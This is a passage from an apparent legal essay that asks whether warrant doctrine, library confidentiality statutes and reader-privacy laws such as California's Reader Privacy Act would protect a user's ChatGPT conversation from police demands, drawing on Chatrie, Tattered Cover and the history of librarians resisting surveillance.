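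After Chatrie, the government would have a weak argument that this case is different because it involves twenty minutes of typing, while Carpenter and Chatrie involved a near-complete record of someone's movements. The detective is choosing one night from an account that may hold years of conversations, much as the Virginia police chose two hours from a database that covered far more.

*Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) explains the test for sharing as a distinction between a company that is the intended recipient of information and one that merely looks after it. The test gives no clear answer for Maya. She wanted OpenAI's software to read her question and reply, but she did not want the company to know about the pills. The Chatrie majority treated Google's receipt of location data as merely what happens when someone uses a service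 on a phone, which describes Maya's position fairly well.

The judge would then consider whether Maya regards the conversation as her own. Her control over it, which made it somewhat like Kerr's locker, counts in her favour, and she may well go back to it if her heart races again. It is also more like a journal than Location History was, because she wrote her part of it. On balance the majority's test favours Maya, though most of the doubt is in the step about sharing.

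The majority wrote throughout about phones. In *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr, whose advice the justices had not taken, says people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on a phone than in what they do at home. If Maya had asked the same question on a desktop computer, the government could argue that she wasn't doing one of "the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It would be a poor argument, since the conversation would be the same and sit on the same servers, but a judge who wanted to read Chatrie narrowly could use it.

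Gorsuch's test is easier to apply. Under OpenAI's terms of use, people keep their rights in what they type and own the replies, which answers the objection that the company wrote half the conversation. Maya can delete the chat, and OpenAI promises not to give its content to the police without a warrant except in an emergency. She therefore has most of the rights that persuaded Gorsuch in Chatrie's case. An order making OpenAI find and copy the conversation would be a search of her effects, and perhaps of her papers. The answer might differ if she had used her employer's account, because she could not have kept the employer out.

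Neither test gives much protection to the rest of her account. Her card number resembles the bank records in Miller, and the time she logged in resembles the numbers dialled in Smith, so the detective could probably still get both with a subpoena.

### Objections

**The assistant reads the message and answers it.** On the business-records view, OpenAI therefore received Maya's question much as her sister would have received a text, so it isn't just a custodian of the message.

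Part of the reply comes from Chatrie, where the majority regarded location data as the user's own even though Google used it to work out people's usual routes, tell them about delays on their commute and recommend places to go. Pfefferkorn adds an argument from the law on electronic communications. When someone visits a website, a computer reads the request and sends something back, and for over 20 years judges have readily called this a communication, with the search terms and form entries counting as its contents. Those rulings were about statutes, however, and don't establish a constitutional right.

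Telling ChatGPT something differs from telling the sister, or Hoffa's associate, because no person learns it. The software doesn't remember Maya as an acquaintance would or go to the police out of conscience. But its operator can scan conversations and decide to call the police, so the difference is smaller than it first looks. This is the hardest objection for the warrant view, and no court decision about email or location data answers it completely.

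**Staff may review the conversation.** The judges in Warshak answered this objection by noting that hotel guests keep a reasonable expectation of privacy even though maids enter their rooms. But they said customers might lose that expectation if their email provider told them it would audit, inspect and monitor their email. Google's warning that human reviewers read some Gemini chats is closer to such a statement than were the terms of NuVox, the provider in Warshak.

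A ruling on privilege supports the same conclusion. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan held in United States v. Heppner that documents a defendant had produced with Claude were not confidential. According to the law firm O'Melveny, he relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows the company to collect conversations for training and disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. He also cited another decision from the same court, which found that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in what they voluntarily disclose to an AI platform that keeps it in the normal course of business.

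Prosecutors will quote that sentence, but it may not apply to the question of whether police need a warrant. A client who shows her lawyer's letter to a friend may lose the privilege, but police still need a warrant to search the drawer where she keeps it. The language about voluntary disclosure in the normal course of business is also close to the reasoning in Miller, which the Supreme Court declined to apply to Chatrie's data four months later. If the possibility of staff access were enough to defeat a person's rights, tenants would have no rights against police searches of their homes, since landlords can enter to make repairs.

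**The company may train on it.** The company benefits from training on users' conversations, which may weaken the case for a warrant because the majority in Chatrie asked whether the user wanted a third party "to see or use" the data. But Google also used location records to improve its apps, and Kagan acknowledged this without changing her conclusion. Gorsuch's valet example also applies, since a car's owner can let someone do certain things with it without allowing everything.

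The government has a better argument against a user who agreed, when asked, to let the company train on her chats, because she wanted the company to use them. But accepting that argument would create a strange rule that gives users who volunteered to improve a product less protection from the police than users who never opened the settings menu. The majority's dislike of deciding rights feature by feature is a reason to avoid such a rule.

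Assistants can pass users' information to other companies through plug-ins. If Maya had asked ChatGPT to book her an appointment through a clinic's app, the clinic would have received her name and her reason for coming.

The objection is partly right here. Maya wanted the clinic to see that information and act on it, so under the majority's test she shared it, and the clinic's booking record would have only whatever protection medical records have. That doesn't mean she gave up protection for OpenAI's copy of the rest of the conversation, just as forwarding one email doesn't give police the right to read the whole mailbox. The difficult cases are those in which an assistant, acting on a general instruction, sends details to services the user never chose and doesn't know about. The user can hardly have wanted those companies to see the details, but each additional copy makes it harder to say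 that the information is still under the user's control.

### Who is arguing for it, and what the courts have done

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that a question to a chatbot is like a draft email or an online document, and that the police must get a warrant for any of them. Its examples include questions about how to obtain abortion pills, stay safe at a protest or leave an abusive partner. EFF wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk demands in court, give warning before complying with a demand so that users can contest it, and publish regular counts of the demands they receive.

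EFF wrote this before Chatrie, yet it said the protection "already exists", which was too strong. Sealed letters have had constitutional protection since the nineteenth century, but the leading decision on email comes from one appeals court, and state supreme courts have disagreed about search terms. There are good arguments for EFF's position, but it is better understood as a view of what the law ought to be.

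The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2026), whose Fourth Amendment Center litigated Chatrie, issued a practice advisory for lawyers on using the decision. The advisory draws a two-part test from the majority opinion. The first part is how sensitive the data is, including whether users reasonably see it as theirs. The second is whether users meant for someone to see or use the data, rather than for a company to process it. The advisory lists AI chats among the kinds of data to which lawyers should apply the ruling, mainly in relation to demands to identify everyone who typed a particular phrase. The association argues that prompts are not materially different from search queries.

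That comparison may understate the case, given how the Pennsylvania justices split over search terms in Kurtz. Suarez and Mieczkowski point out that a search is a few words, whereas people often reason aloud and disclose their motives in a prompt. They also see a First Amendment argument in this. In Seymour, a case about Google searches, Colorado's supreme court held that because searching is a form of expression, judges must examine a warrant for someone's search history with "scrupulous exactitude". On that reasoning, a warrant for Maya's conversation would need even closer scrutiny.

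Judges have had few chances to rule on any of this. The Congressional Research Service noted that gap in May 2026, and a dispute the next month did not fill it. Prosecutors in Manhattan had a warrant for the ChatGPT records of Kim, a man they had charged with securities fraud. Inner City Press (2026) reported that his lawyers asked Judge Lorna Schofield to block the warrant, saying that it was too broad, had the wrong dates and would expose his communications with them. She told OpenAI not to respond while she considered the request. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, she then refused to block the warrant but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later.

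The prosecutors already had a warrant, so Schofield did not need to decide whether one was required. The question will probably go undecided in other cases too, because OpenAI asks for a warrant before it releases content, and investigators usually find it simpler to get one than to fight. A court is more likely to have to decide it in a case involving a company with a looser policy. Pfefferkorn notes that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", although the FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's Grok prompts.

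### What a warrant would be worth to Maya

A court can agree that police needed a warrant and still admit the evidence. Warshak showed that agents needed a warrant for his emails, but the court let the prosecution use them because the agents had relied in good faith on the Stored Communications Act. Chatrie's case may have the same result. Most of the Fourth Circuit judges who thought the police had searched his records also thought that the good-faith exception applied.

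Fourth Amendment rights are also personal. The detective is investigating Maya's friend. If he obtained Maya's conversation unlawfully and used it against the friend, the friend could not have it excluded, because the detective invaded Maya's privacy, not the friend's. Only Maya could object, and only if prosecutors used the conversation against her. In practice, she would depend on OpenAI refusing to hand it over.

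Warrants are not hard to get, either. Solove cites a study of warrant reviews in which judges eventually approved 98 per cent of applications, over 93 per cent of them on first submission. The median review took three minutes. He also points out that a warrant authorises a search for evidence of anything the legislature has made a crime, which in some states now includes abortion. Taking a friend's prescription pills is generally a crime too, so Maya's question about whether she needed a hospital is evidence against her. Solove asks whether the law should protect some records even from a warrant, as it already protects what people tell their lawyers and priests.

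## Why librarians keep reading records secret, and the case for extending that to chatbots

Librarians already follow a rule that gives people part of what Solove asks for. If Maya had taken her question to a reference librarian, the librarian would have treated it as confidential, probably kept no record of it, and told the detective nothing until he came back with a court order or something like it. On the library view, ChatGPT did the same job for Maya, so its record of her question deserves the same protection. Police can still get reading records under the librarians' rule, which protects people mainly by leaving little to hand over and by having someone object before handing it over.

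### How librarians came to the rule

Early public libraries had no rule requiring them to keep reading records secret. In June 1906 New York police arrested Henry Melnek, a 19-year-old immigrant, for stealing two books from the Astor Library, a forerunner of the New York Public Library. Agents of the Russian government, who were watching for readers of anarchist books, had followed him home. *The Evolution of Privacy within the American Library Association, 1906–2002* (Witt, 2017) recounts the case from newspaper reports. The librarian told the court that Melnek usually asked for books on anarchy and socialism, and kept only the agents' identities confidential. The library profession did not protest.

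In 1911 Arthur Bostwick, a former president of the American Library Association (ALA), described how police, private detectives, creditors and a wife looking for her runaway husband had all used libraries' registration lists. He thought a library should reveal a reader's whereabouts against the reader's wishes only if a court ordered it, partly because people would otherwise stop holding library cards.

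The ALA's 1939 Code of Ethics required librarians to "treat as confidential any private information obtained through contact with library patrons". Witt finds that the association adopted the code mainly to give librarians the standing of doctors and lawyers, whose codes already required confidentiality, rather than out of concern for readers. Many librarians were out of work in the Depression. A draft from November 1938 had dropped the confidentiality duty.

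The current Article III covers "information sought or received" as well as what people borrow. The American Library Association's *Privacy*, an official interpretation last amended in June 2025, applies this to reference questions and interviews, and to digital interactions. Reference questions resemble chatbot prompts more closely than borrowing records do.

In 1970, tax investigators tried to get library borrowing records in Milwaukee and Atlanta to find people interested in bomb-making. The ALA responded the following January with its *Policy on Confidentiality of Library Records* (1971). It says libraries should refuse to show government agencies any records that name users unless the agency has a legally authorised "process, order or subpoena", and should resist even then until the agency has shown a court good cause. This is weaker than the warrant view in one respect, because a subpoena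 can be enough and the agency does not have to show probable cause.

Libraries get more protection from not keeping records. The ALA advises them to keep data on library use only as long as necessary and to anonymise it where possible. In early 2002 the Texas Rangers, a state police force, asked the El Paso Public Library for its computer sign-up sheets because someone had sent a threat from a library computer. The director, Carol Brey-Casiano, asked for a court order. The Rangers returned with one the next day, but staff had shredded the sheets, as they did every night. According to the ALA Archives' *15 Years of Fear*, police interviewed all her staff before the authorities dropped the charges against her for withholding information.

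Routine shredding protected everyone who had used the computers that day, including whoever sent the threat. Under a warrant requirement, the police could have obtained the sheets once a judge approved. Anyone who wants chatbot companies to follow libraries' example has to accept that some lawful demands will turn up nothing.

### The FBI's interest in library users

From the 1960s, FBI agents asked librarians to watch for and report users who seemed suspicious or had foreign-sounding names. The bureau called this the Library Awareness Program and said its purpose was to stop Soviet-bloc agents from collecting technical information in American science libraries. After an agent visited a Columbia University library in June 1987, a librarian there told the American Library Association, which took the story to The New York Times. The paper ran it on the front page on 18 September 1987 (Today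 in Civil Liberties History, *New York Times Exposes FBI Library Awareness Program*).

The FBI said it had confined the programme to the New York area. In June 1988 Duane Webster of the Association of Research Libraries told a House subcommittee that 18 libraries had reported being approached, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). That November the FBI's director, William Sessions, agreed to restrict the programme sharply, promising that agents would not go around library managers, ask about people with foreign-sounding names or accents, or request records of what people chose to read. The bureau reserved the right to contact libraries outside the New York area when it suspected spying, the Los Angeles Times reported.

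Documents that came out later showed that the FBI had also run checks on 266 people after the programme became public, to find out whether the Soviet Union was behind the criticism. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Checked on Critics of Its Library Probes* reports that a spokesman called these checks minimal and described the programme as a narrow response to a real threat. The librarians won this dispute without a court ruling, relying on the code, the press and Congress.

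### Section 215 and the Connecticut letter

The USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, reopened the dispute. Before it, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could require records only from transport and communications carriers, hotels and similar places, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. Section 215 extended this to "any tangible thing" from anyone. It also removed the requirement for specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent. The section did not mention libraries, but *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) reports that librarians opposed it so strongly that it became known as the "library provision". The Attorney General, John Ashcroft, complained of "baseless hysteria".

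Ashcroft had a point about section 215 itself. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2007) found that the FBI obtained no section 215 orders for library records from 2002 to 2005. Officials began a few applications but withdrew them before they reached the court. In 2006 Congress required one of three top FBI officials to personally approve any application for library or bookshop records that identify people. The section expired on 15 March 2020, except for investigations and offences that predate its expiry.

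The FBI could also demand records without going to court, using a national security letter. George Christian ran Library Connection, a group of 27 libraries around Hartford, Connecticut, that shared a computer system. On 13 July 2005 an FBI agent handed him a letter demanding subscriber information for anyone connected with a particular IP address during a 45-minute period on 15 February. Someone had sent a terrorist threat in that period, according to AviationPros' *Librarian who Fended Off FBI Warns Against Government Secrecy in Terrorism Investigations*. The letter barred him from telling anyone about it.

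The address belonged to a router at one of the libraries, and after five months nobody could tell who had been using which computer. Christian told a Senate subcommittee that he understood the demand to cover every patron of that library (*Testimony of George Christian*, 2007). He also noticed the letter was almost two months old, so he doubted the matter was urgent.

He and three colleagues sued in August 2005 as "John Doe", with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Because their identities were secret, they had to watch their hearing on closed-circuit television from a locked room in another courthouse. On 9 September, Judge Janet Hall of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut ruled in *Doe v. Gonzales* (2005) that the gag was a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Such a ban must pass the strictest constitutional test, and she found that the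 government had not shown that this one did. The government appealed, so the librarians stayed silent while Congress debated renewing the Act. President Bush signed the renewal on 9 March 2006. The Justice Department lifted the gag on 12 April, and the FBI abandoned the demand a few weeks later without receiving the records.

No court decided whether the FBI had been entitled to the information. The librarians objected to the letter because it was secret, covered everyone in the building and did not need a judge's approval. Christian told the senators that libraries accept subpoenas and court orders if a judge reviews them, and the ACLU's *Government Drops Demand for Library Records* (2006) noted that the librarians might have complied with a similar demand if a judge had approved it.

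### Why reading might need more protection

The legal scholar Julie Cohen made a legal argument for keeping reading records secret in *A Right to Read Anonymously* (1996). She was writing about software that would let copyright owners log every essay a customer opened online, and charge for it. Reading shapes much of what people think before they say it. Cohen argued that it is so closely tied to thought and speech that the First Amendment, which protects free expression, should guarantee a right to read anonymously. She also pointed out that the logging was unnecessary, because a company could take payment and deliver the essay without keeping a permanent record of the customer.

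Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, developed a broader theory in *Intellectual Privacy* (2008). He starts with freedom of thought and extends protection to private spaces for thinking, the right to read, and confidential communication with other people. By this reasoning, Maya's conversation deserves more protection than a library loan record, which shows only that someone borrowed a book. She was working out what to do, reading the replies and putting her fears into words in the same few minutes.

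Richards also thinks companies should adopt librarians' standards. According to Washington University in St. Louis, he argues that any professional or company holding reader records should have to get the reader's express consent before disclosing them.

Words are often good evidence, and any defense of the theory must account for that. The Supreme Court held in Wisconsin v. Mitchell (1993) that the First Amendment does not stop prosecutors from using what a defendant said to prove motive or intent. If a person's speeches are admissible, it is hard to see why a list of what he read should be off limits altogether. Cohen and Richards have a better case for making the government justify a search before making it. If the government looks first, an innocent person has already lost the privacy the theory is meant to protect, and other readers have learned that it can happen to them. The theory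 assumes that this discourages people from reading, and the evidence for that is a separate question.

### Booksellers in court

In 1963 Texas officers with a warrant for Communist Party literature searched John Stanford's home and took some 2,000 books, pamphlets and papers, including works by Pope John XXIII and Justice Hugo Black. In Stanford v. Texas (1965) the Supreme Court held that a warrant to seize books for the ideas in them must describe the books with "the most scrupulous exactitude". The phrase that Colorado's judges applied to Google searches in Seymour comes from this line of cases.

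The rule makes a judge read the application more carefully, but it does not give the person who holds the material a hearing. In Zurcher v. Stanford Daily (1978), police had searched a student newspaper's office for photographs of a violent demonstration. The newspaper argued that they should have used a subpoena, which it could have contested before handing anything over. The Court held that a warrant is enough if the judge applies the ordinary requirements with scrupulous exactitude.

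Booksellers have won more protection than this. In 1998 Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel investigating President Bill Clinton, subpoenaed the Washington bookshop Kramerbooks for records of what Monica Lewinsky had bought. The shop objected, and Judge Norma Holloway Johnson held that the First Amendment applied, so Starr had to show a compelling need for the records and a sufficient connection between them and his investigation. She never had to decide whether he had met that test, because Lewinsky's lawyers agreed to provide the information.

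The strongest ruling came from Colorado. In 2000 a drug task force searched a mobile home and found a methamphetamine laboratory in a bedroom and, nearby, two new-looking manuals on making drugs. Officers had earlier found an envelope from the Tattered Cover bookshop in Denver in the rubbish outside, with an invoice number and a resident's name on it. They thought the invoice would prove that the resident had bought the manuals. After the shop refused a subpoena, they obtained a warrant for that invoice and for records of everything he had bought over 30 days.

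The shop's owner, Joyce Meskis, asked the courts to block the search. A trial judge allowed the police only the invoice. In *Tattered Cover, Inc. v. City of Thornton* (2002), the Colorado Supreme Court denied them even that. It relied on the state constitution, which it could read as giving more protection than the U.S. Supreme Court had found in the federal one in *Zurcher*.

The decision added two requirements to an ordinary warrant. Police usually make their case for a warrant to a judge alone, but in Colorado the bookseller must have a chance to argue against it at a hearing before any search. Police must also show a compelling need for the particular record, great enough to outweigh the harm to readers. The judge considers whether police could prove the point another way, whether the warrant is too broad, and whether police want the record because of what the books say. In this case,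 the police had other ways to show who used the bedroom, and they wanted the invoice because the manuals were about making drugs.

In the last of these cases, prosecutors had no interest in what anyone had read. A grand jury in Madison, Wisconsin, was investigating Robert D'Angelo, a city official who sold used books through Amazon, for fraud and tax evasion. In 2006 prosecutors subpoenaed his customers' names to find witnesses, and later reduced their request to 120. Amazon refused. Magistrate Judge Stephen Crocker thought that if word of the subpoena got out, the effect "would frost keyboards across America". His solution was to have Amazon write to customers and ask for volunteers. Prosecutors then found their witnesses another way and withdrew the subpoena, and the court unsealed the ruling in November 2007.

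Crocker found a way to investigate a crime without opening the records of uninvolved readers, and his approach would suit many demands for chat logs. But single federal judges decided Kramerbooks and the Amazon case, so those rulings bind no other court, and Tattered Cover binds only Colorado courts. All three cases also depended on a seller willing to refuse, because customers of a bookshop that complied quietly would not have known there was anything to contest.

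### Is ChatGPT a reference librarian?

Maya's first question, whether two pills and a racing heart meant she should go to hospital, was much like those that reference librarians help people look up. Librarians understood long ago why people need privacy for such questions. In 1915 William Warner Bishop, one of the founders of library science, complained that libraries often had nowhere "to take an embarrassed inquirer". Justice Wecht's opinion in Kurtz unintentionally supports the comparison, since he suggested that people who want to keep a search from Google can read about the subject in a library. If the library is the private alternative, it is odd that the same question should lose its protection because someone asked a chatbot at 1:40 a.m., when the library was shut.

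The profit motive of AI companies is a weak objection to extending the rule to chatbots. Kramerbooks, Tattered Cover and Amazon were all businesses, and judges still protected their customers. Librarians adopted their own code partly because they wanted professional status, so mixed motives don't disqualify a rule. But AI companies lack a professional body that would object if one of them dropped the rule, as ALA members objected in 1959 when a committee proposed vaguer wording for their code.

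The comparison is weaker for the rest of what Maya typed. A loan record shows what someone was interested in, and the police have to guess why. Maya wrote down what she had taken and how she felt, and her photo shows whose pills they were. That is closer to a witness statement than to a reading list. An assistant can also draft a letter, recommend a course of action or book an appointment. If someone asks it to write and send a threatening email, the request is an act, and a theory about freedom to read gives little reason to protect the record of it.

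The Colorado test handles this better than simply accepting or rejecting the analogy. Suppose a judge held a Tattered Cover hearing on Maya's conversation. The detective wants to know who supplied the pills, and it counts in his favour that this interest doesn't depend on what she had been reading. OpenAI could reply that the pharmacy has a record of the friend's prescription and that the detective hasn't tried asking Maya. If the judge still found a compelling need, the judge could give him the photo and the first message but withhold the later questions about symptoms. An ordinary warrant would give him the whole conversation.

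But holding such a hearing for every request would be burdensome. Tattered Cover concerned one invoice from one shop, while OpenAI receives several requests for content a week, many of them presumably urgent or uncontroversial. Courts could limit hearings to cases where the company or the user objects, though this would bring back the problem of the bookshop that complies quietly.

The most serious difference between libraries and chatbots is record-keeping. Libraries have no reason to keep a record of a loan once the book is returned, whereas ChatGPT saves conversations by default, partly so that users can return to them. Under the ALA's standards, libraries should turn off all nonessential data collection by default and let users opt in. A chatbot that followed those standards would save conversations only if users chose to have them saved.

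AI companies could keep fewer records than they do. Temporary chats and zero data retention show that assistants can work without long storage. But the companies have a reason to keep records that libraries never had. A library lends the same chemistry textbook to everyone, whereas an assistant can write new instructions for a particular person's project, including a harmful one. The risk of such misuse can justify a short retention period, such as Anthropic's 30 days for its most capable models, but not keeping every conversation indefinitely.

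AI tools are now arriving in libraries, and Daignault, Lim and Ferri (2026) warn in *Library Patron Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that people who use a chatbot on a library computer assume it is as confidential as a conversation with staff. Suppliers of e-books and databases are also building AI into their products, often to recommend titles based on what someone has already read. Daignault, Lim and Ferri think that patron privacy currently "relies on good behavior from companies, rather than good lawmaking from legislators". They want states to update their library laws, suppliers to tighten their privacy policies, and libraries to train staff and the public.

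They overstate one risk by describing prompts as routinely going back into the model's training data, which is not true of business accounts or of users who opt out. Their central worry doesn't depend on this, because a company that never trains on a conversation may still store it and receive a subpoena for it.

The ALA recommends that libraries sign contracts under which the library owns its users' data, can audit how the supplier stores it, and must give permission before the supplier shares it. If Maya had used a chatbot that her library provided on these terms, the supplier might have deleted the conversation by morning. She would still need a statute to protect anything that remained, because a contract could not stop a subpoena.

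## Whether library and reader-privacy laws reach a chatbot

Nearly every state has a statute protecting the privacy of library records, and California and Delaware have one for booksellers. Neither kind protects OpenAI's copy of a user's conversation, because the library statutes cover records of library use and the bookseller statutes cover records of books. If a library or an e-book shop offers the chatbot, whether these laws protect the conversation depends on the state.

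### What the library statutes protect

According to the ALA's *State Privacy Laws Regarding Library Records*, 48 states and the District of Columbia have laws that keep library records confidential, while Kentucky and Hawaii rely on official opinions. Hawaii's protection is firmer than an opinion alone would make it, because the Hawaii Department of Education's *Hawaii Administrative Rules* require the state's public libraries to keep information that identifies a customer confidential, with exceptions such as consent, a court order or a subpoena.

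The statutes differ most on what counts as a record. Florida protects registration details and the names of people "who borrow particular books and other materials". That wording probably doesn't cover a question put to a librarian, since a question is not a loan. New York State's *Library records* (2022), a section of the state's rules of evidence, goes further, covering "computer database searches" and "reference queries". California includes "information requests, or inquiries", and Vermont includes "research questions posed". The comparison below draws mainly on the 50-state survey by Daignault and colleagues.

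| | Records covered | Who must keep them confidential | What opens them to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Loans, database searches, reference queries | Libraries | Subpoena or court order |
| California | Loans, database searches, information requests | Publicly funded libraries, and companies that store records for them | Court order |
| Ohio | Registration details, materials requested, questions put to a librarian | Libraries | Subpoena, search warrant or other court order |
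| Michigan | Anything identifying a patron, or what the patron requested or obtained | Libraries, their staff, and contractors working under a written contract | Court order, after the library has had a chance to object |
| Missouri | Library material a person requested, used or borrowed | Libraries, and outside companies that keep their records | Court order, if needed for public safety or to prosecute a crime |
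| Nebraska | Anything that identifies a patron using the library | Nobody: the custodian may withhold the records | The custodian's decision |

In New York and Ohio, a prosecutor can get library records with a subpoena, the same kind of demand used to get Mitch Miller's bank records. If Maya had emailed her question to a reference librarian, Ohio's library statute would have let the detective get it with less legal process than OpenAI's policy requires for her chat. In Arkansas, by contrast, police need a search warrant, and courts can't admit records at any trial or hearing if they were obtained in breach of the statute.

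Nebraska's rule is weak because it is only an exception to the state's open-records law. Such exceptions stop a neighbour or a reporter from using that law to find out what someone borrowed, but do little to restrain the police. Kentucky's protection is weaker still, because its attorney general has advised that libraries may refuse to disclose what people borrow, but a library that leaves its records open to the public faces no penalty.

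Courts can usually override even a firm duty of confidentiality. In State v. Hilton (2011), a Washington State appeals court held that the state's library statute "does not create a privilege", so a subpoena could reach the records. Judges can still refuse excessive demands. In 2010 a federal judge in Florida blocked the defendants in a road-accident suit from obtaining a list of the library books on brain injuries that the injured person's family had borrowed.

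### A chatbot in the library

Suppose Maya opens her own ChatGPT account on a computer at her public library in Ohio. She leaves a record in two places. The library knows who used the computer and when, and most states would probably protect that information. Oklahoma's attorney general concluded in 2005 that libraries must keep such lists confidential even if someone used the computer for something illegal. OpenAI, which is not a library, has the conversation itself. Daignault and colleagues think that even Arkansas's phrase "computer database searches" probably means searches of the library's own systems, not ChatGPT.

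A patron has a stronger claim to privacy if the library offers its own assistant. A New York case from 1997 supports treating those conversations as library records. The printing company Quad/Graphics believed that employees were using its computers to reach the internet through a regional library system's online service, and it asked the library system for the identification numbers it had issued to them. The court refused to order disclosure, holding that the information was confidential and that granting the request would invite others like it. Daignault and colleagues infer that New York would probably protect conversations with an assistant that a library system runs for its patrons.

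Ohio's wording is less clear. It protects what a person provides to help "a librarian" answer a question, and a court would have to decide whether a chatbot on the library's website counts as one. I think it should, because the person is asking the library for information either way, and the statute also protects records that identify someone as having requested material on a particular subject.

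The laws leave a bigger gap around the outside company that runs the assistant. Most states' laws bind only the library and its staff, so a detective could demand the conversations from the vendor instead. Vermont has one of the broadest definitions of a record, including any "library service or consultation" a patron requests, yet Daignault and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't stop a private AI company from disclosing conversations unless the library's contract forbids it. Michigan, Missouri and California close this gap. In Michigan, the vendor of a library's assistant could not release a transcript on its own initiative, and the library could argue against disclosure in court.

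Some recent changes to library laws have weakened readers' privacy. In 2023 the Colorado Court of Appeals held that the state's statute protected the identity of someone who had asked a library to reconsider a book, and the legislature then amended the statute to exclude such requests. New Hampshire gave parents access to all of their minor children's library records from January 2026.

### The California Reader Privacy Act, clause by clause

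In 2011, a Californian who bought an e-book had less privacy protection than one who borrowed the same title from a library. EFF and the ACLU sponsored a bill to fix this, and Google supported it. State senator Leland Yee, who wrote the bill, said people should be able to buy books "without fear of government intrusion and witch hunts", according to infoDOCKET's *Roundup* (2011). The law took effect on 1 January 2012.

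The reach of the California Legislature's *Reader Privacy Act* (2011) depends on how it defines a book, a book service and a provider. A book is "paginated or similarly organized content" in any format, of a type normally published in a volume or a finite number of volumes. The definition excludes magazines and newspapers. A book service is one whose "primary purpose" is to sell, rent or lend books, or to let people browse or view them. A general store is exempt if books make up no more than 2 per cent of its US sales of consumer products. A provider is any commercial entity that offers a book service to the public.

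Within those limits the protection is broad. It covers any information associated with a particular user's access to a book or a book service, even in part, and includes IP addresses. A police force that wants such information needs a court order, and the judge must make three findings:

- There is probable cause to believe the information is relevant evidence of an offence, and one of the state's ordinary grounds for a search warrant applies.
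- The police have a compelling interest in obtaining it.
- They cannot get it by less intrusive means.

The police must also notify the provider in time for it to appear in court and contest the order. The legislature wrote into the statute much of what Colorado's judges had required in Tattered Cover. The reader gets notice only when the police carry out the order, and a judge can delay that notice for up to 90 days, so in a criminal investigation she depends on the provider to object. Readers have more protection when the demand comes from a private litigant or an agency that does not enforce criminal law, because the provider must then warn the reader and give her at least 35 days to go to court before it discloses anything.

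There are exceptions for consent, for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and for evidence of a crime against the provider or the reader. In an emergency, the agency must give the provider a written statement of the facts within 48 hours. Ordinary search warrants are enough in cases of child sexual exploitation.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the Act. A provider that knowingly gives information to the government in breach of it owes the reader at most $500 per violation, and public prosecutors can recover up to $500 more. Evidence obtained in breach is inadmissible in civil and administrative proceedings, but the clause does not mention criminal trials, where a reader has most to lose. The Act also defines "government entity" as a state or local agency, which excludes the FBI. Even if it covered federal agencies, a federal demand would prevail over a conflicting state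 law.

One clause would be useful for chatbots whatever else a legislature decided. It requires every provider that has disclosed information about more than 30 users to publish an annual report on how many demands it received, how often it disclosed information, and how often it or the reader objected. OpenAI and other AI companies publish their counts voluntarily.

### Three requests under the California definitions

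In one afternoon, a ChatGPT user in California might ask for a summary of a novel, an explanation of a medical condition and a draft of a letter to her landlord.

The first request comes closest to being covered by the Act, because a novel is plainly a book and the request shows what she is reading or plans to read. But OpenAI is not a provider, because supplying books is not ChatGPT's primary purpose. It is also doubtful that reading a summary counts as "viewing" the novel. If she had typed the same request into an assistant built into an e-book shop's reading app, the shop would be a provider and the request would be information about her use of a book, so the police would need the full court order.

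The answer to the medical question also falls outside the definition of a book, because ChatGPT writes it for her on the spot and nobody publishes it in a volume. If she had bought a medical guide from an online bookshop and read the relevant chapter, the Act would have protected both the purchase and the pages she viewed. The medical question is the request most like Maya's.

The letter is furthest from what the Act covers, since she is writing rather than reading. Widening "book" to include anything an assistant generates would cover the medical explanation fairly easily. To cover the letter, a legislature would also have to protect what people write, and it would need a different justification from the one librarians give for protecting loan records.

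### Delaware, Missouri and Robert Bork's videos

Delaware's Online Privacy and Protection Act of 2015, like California's Act, restricts what e-book services may disclose about their readers. It too covers only services whose primary purpose is to provide books, so it leaves out general-purpose assistants.

Missouri amended its library statute to define e-books and digital resources, and Arizona also added e-books to its own. Missouri's statute doesn't protect the customers of a commercial bookshop, but it does bind the companies that keep libraries' records. A patron can complain to the attorney general within 180 days or sue for damages. For a chatbot that a library supplies, Missouri's approach works better than California's Reader Privacy Act, because the vendor's duty depends on its contract with the library, not on whether its product resembles a book.

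Congress has passed a law of this kind for videos. In September 1987, while the Senate was considering Judge Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, a reporter for the Washington City Paper asked a local video shop what Bork had rented and got a list of 146 films. The titles were unremarkable, but members of Congress from both parties were alarmed that anyone could get such a list, and Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the following year.

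Under the Act, a video business may not knowingly disclose which titles a customer requested or obtained. Police need a warrant, a grand jury subpoena or a court order. For a court order, they must show probable cause to believe that the records are relevant and give the customer notice first. A customer can sue for at least $2,500, while a reader who sues under California's Reader Privacy Act can recover at most $500 per violation. The business must also destroy records within a year of no longer needing them, which the Reader Privacy Act does not require. An early version of the bill also covered library records, but senators dropped that part because they could not settle how it would apply to law enforcement.

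The Video Privacy Protection Act covers businesses that rent, sell or deliver "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". The phrase "similar audio visual materials" let the Act reach beyond cassettes, and in 2012 a federal judge in California allowed a suit against the streaming service Hulu to proceed. No reading of the definition would cover a typed conversation, however. Video titles are also simpler to protect than chat logs, because the law only has to forbid a shop from linking a customer's name to a title, while one chat log can contain a reading list, a medical history and a threat.

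### Bills on AI conversations

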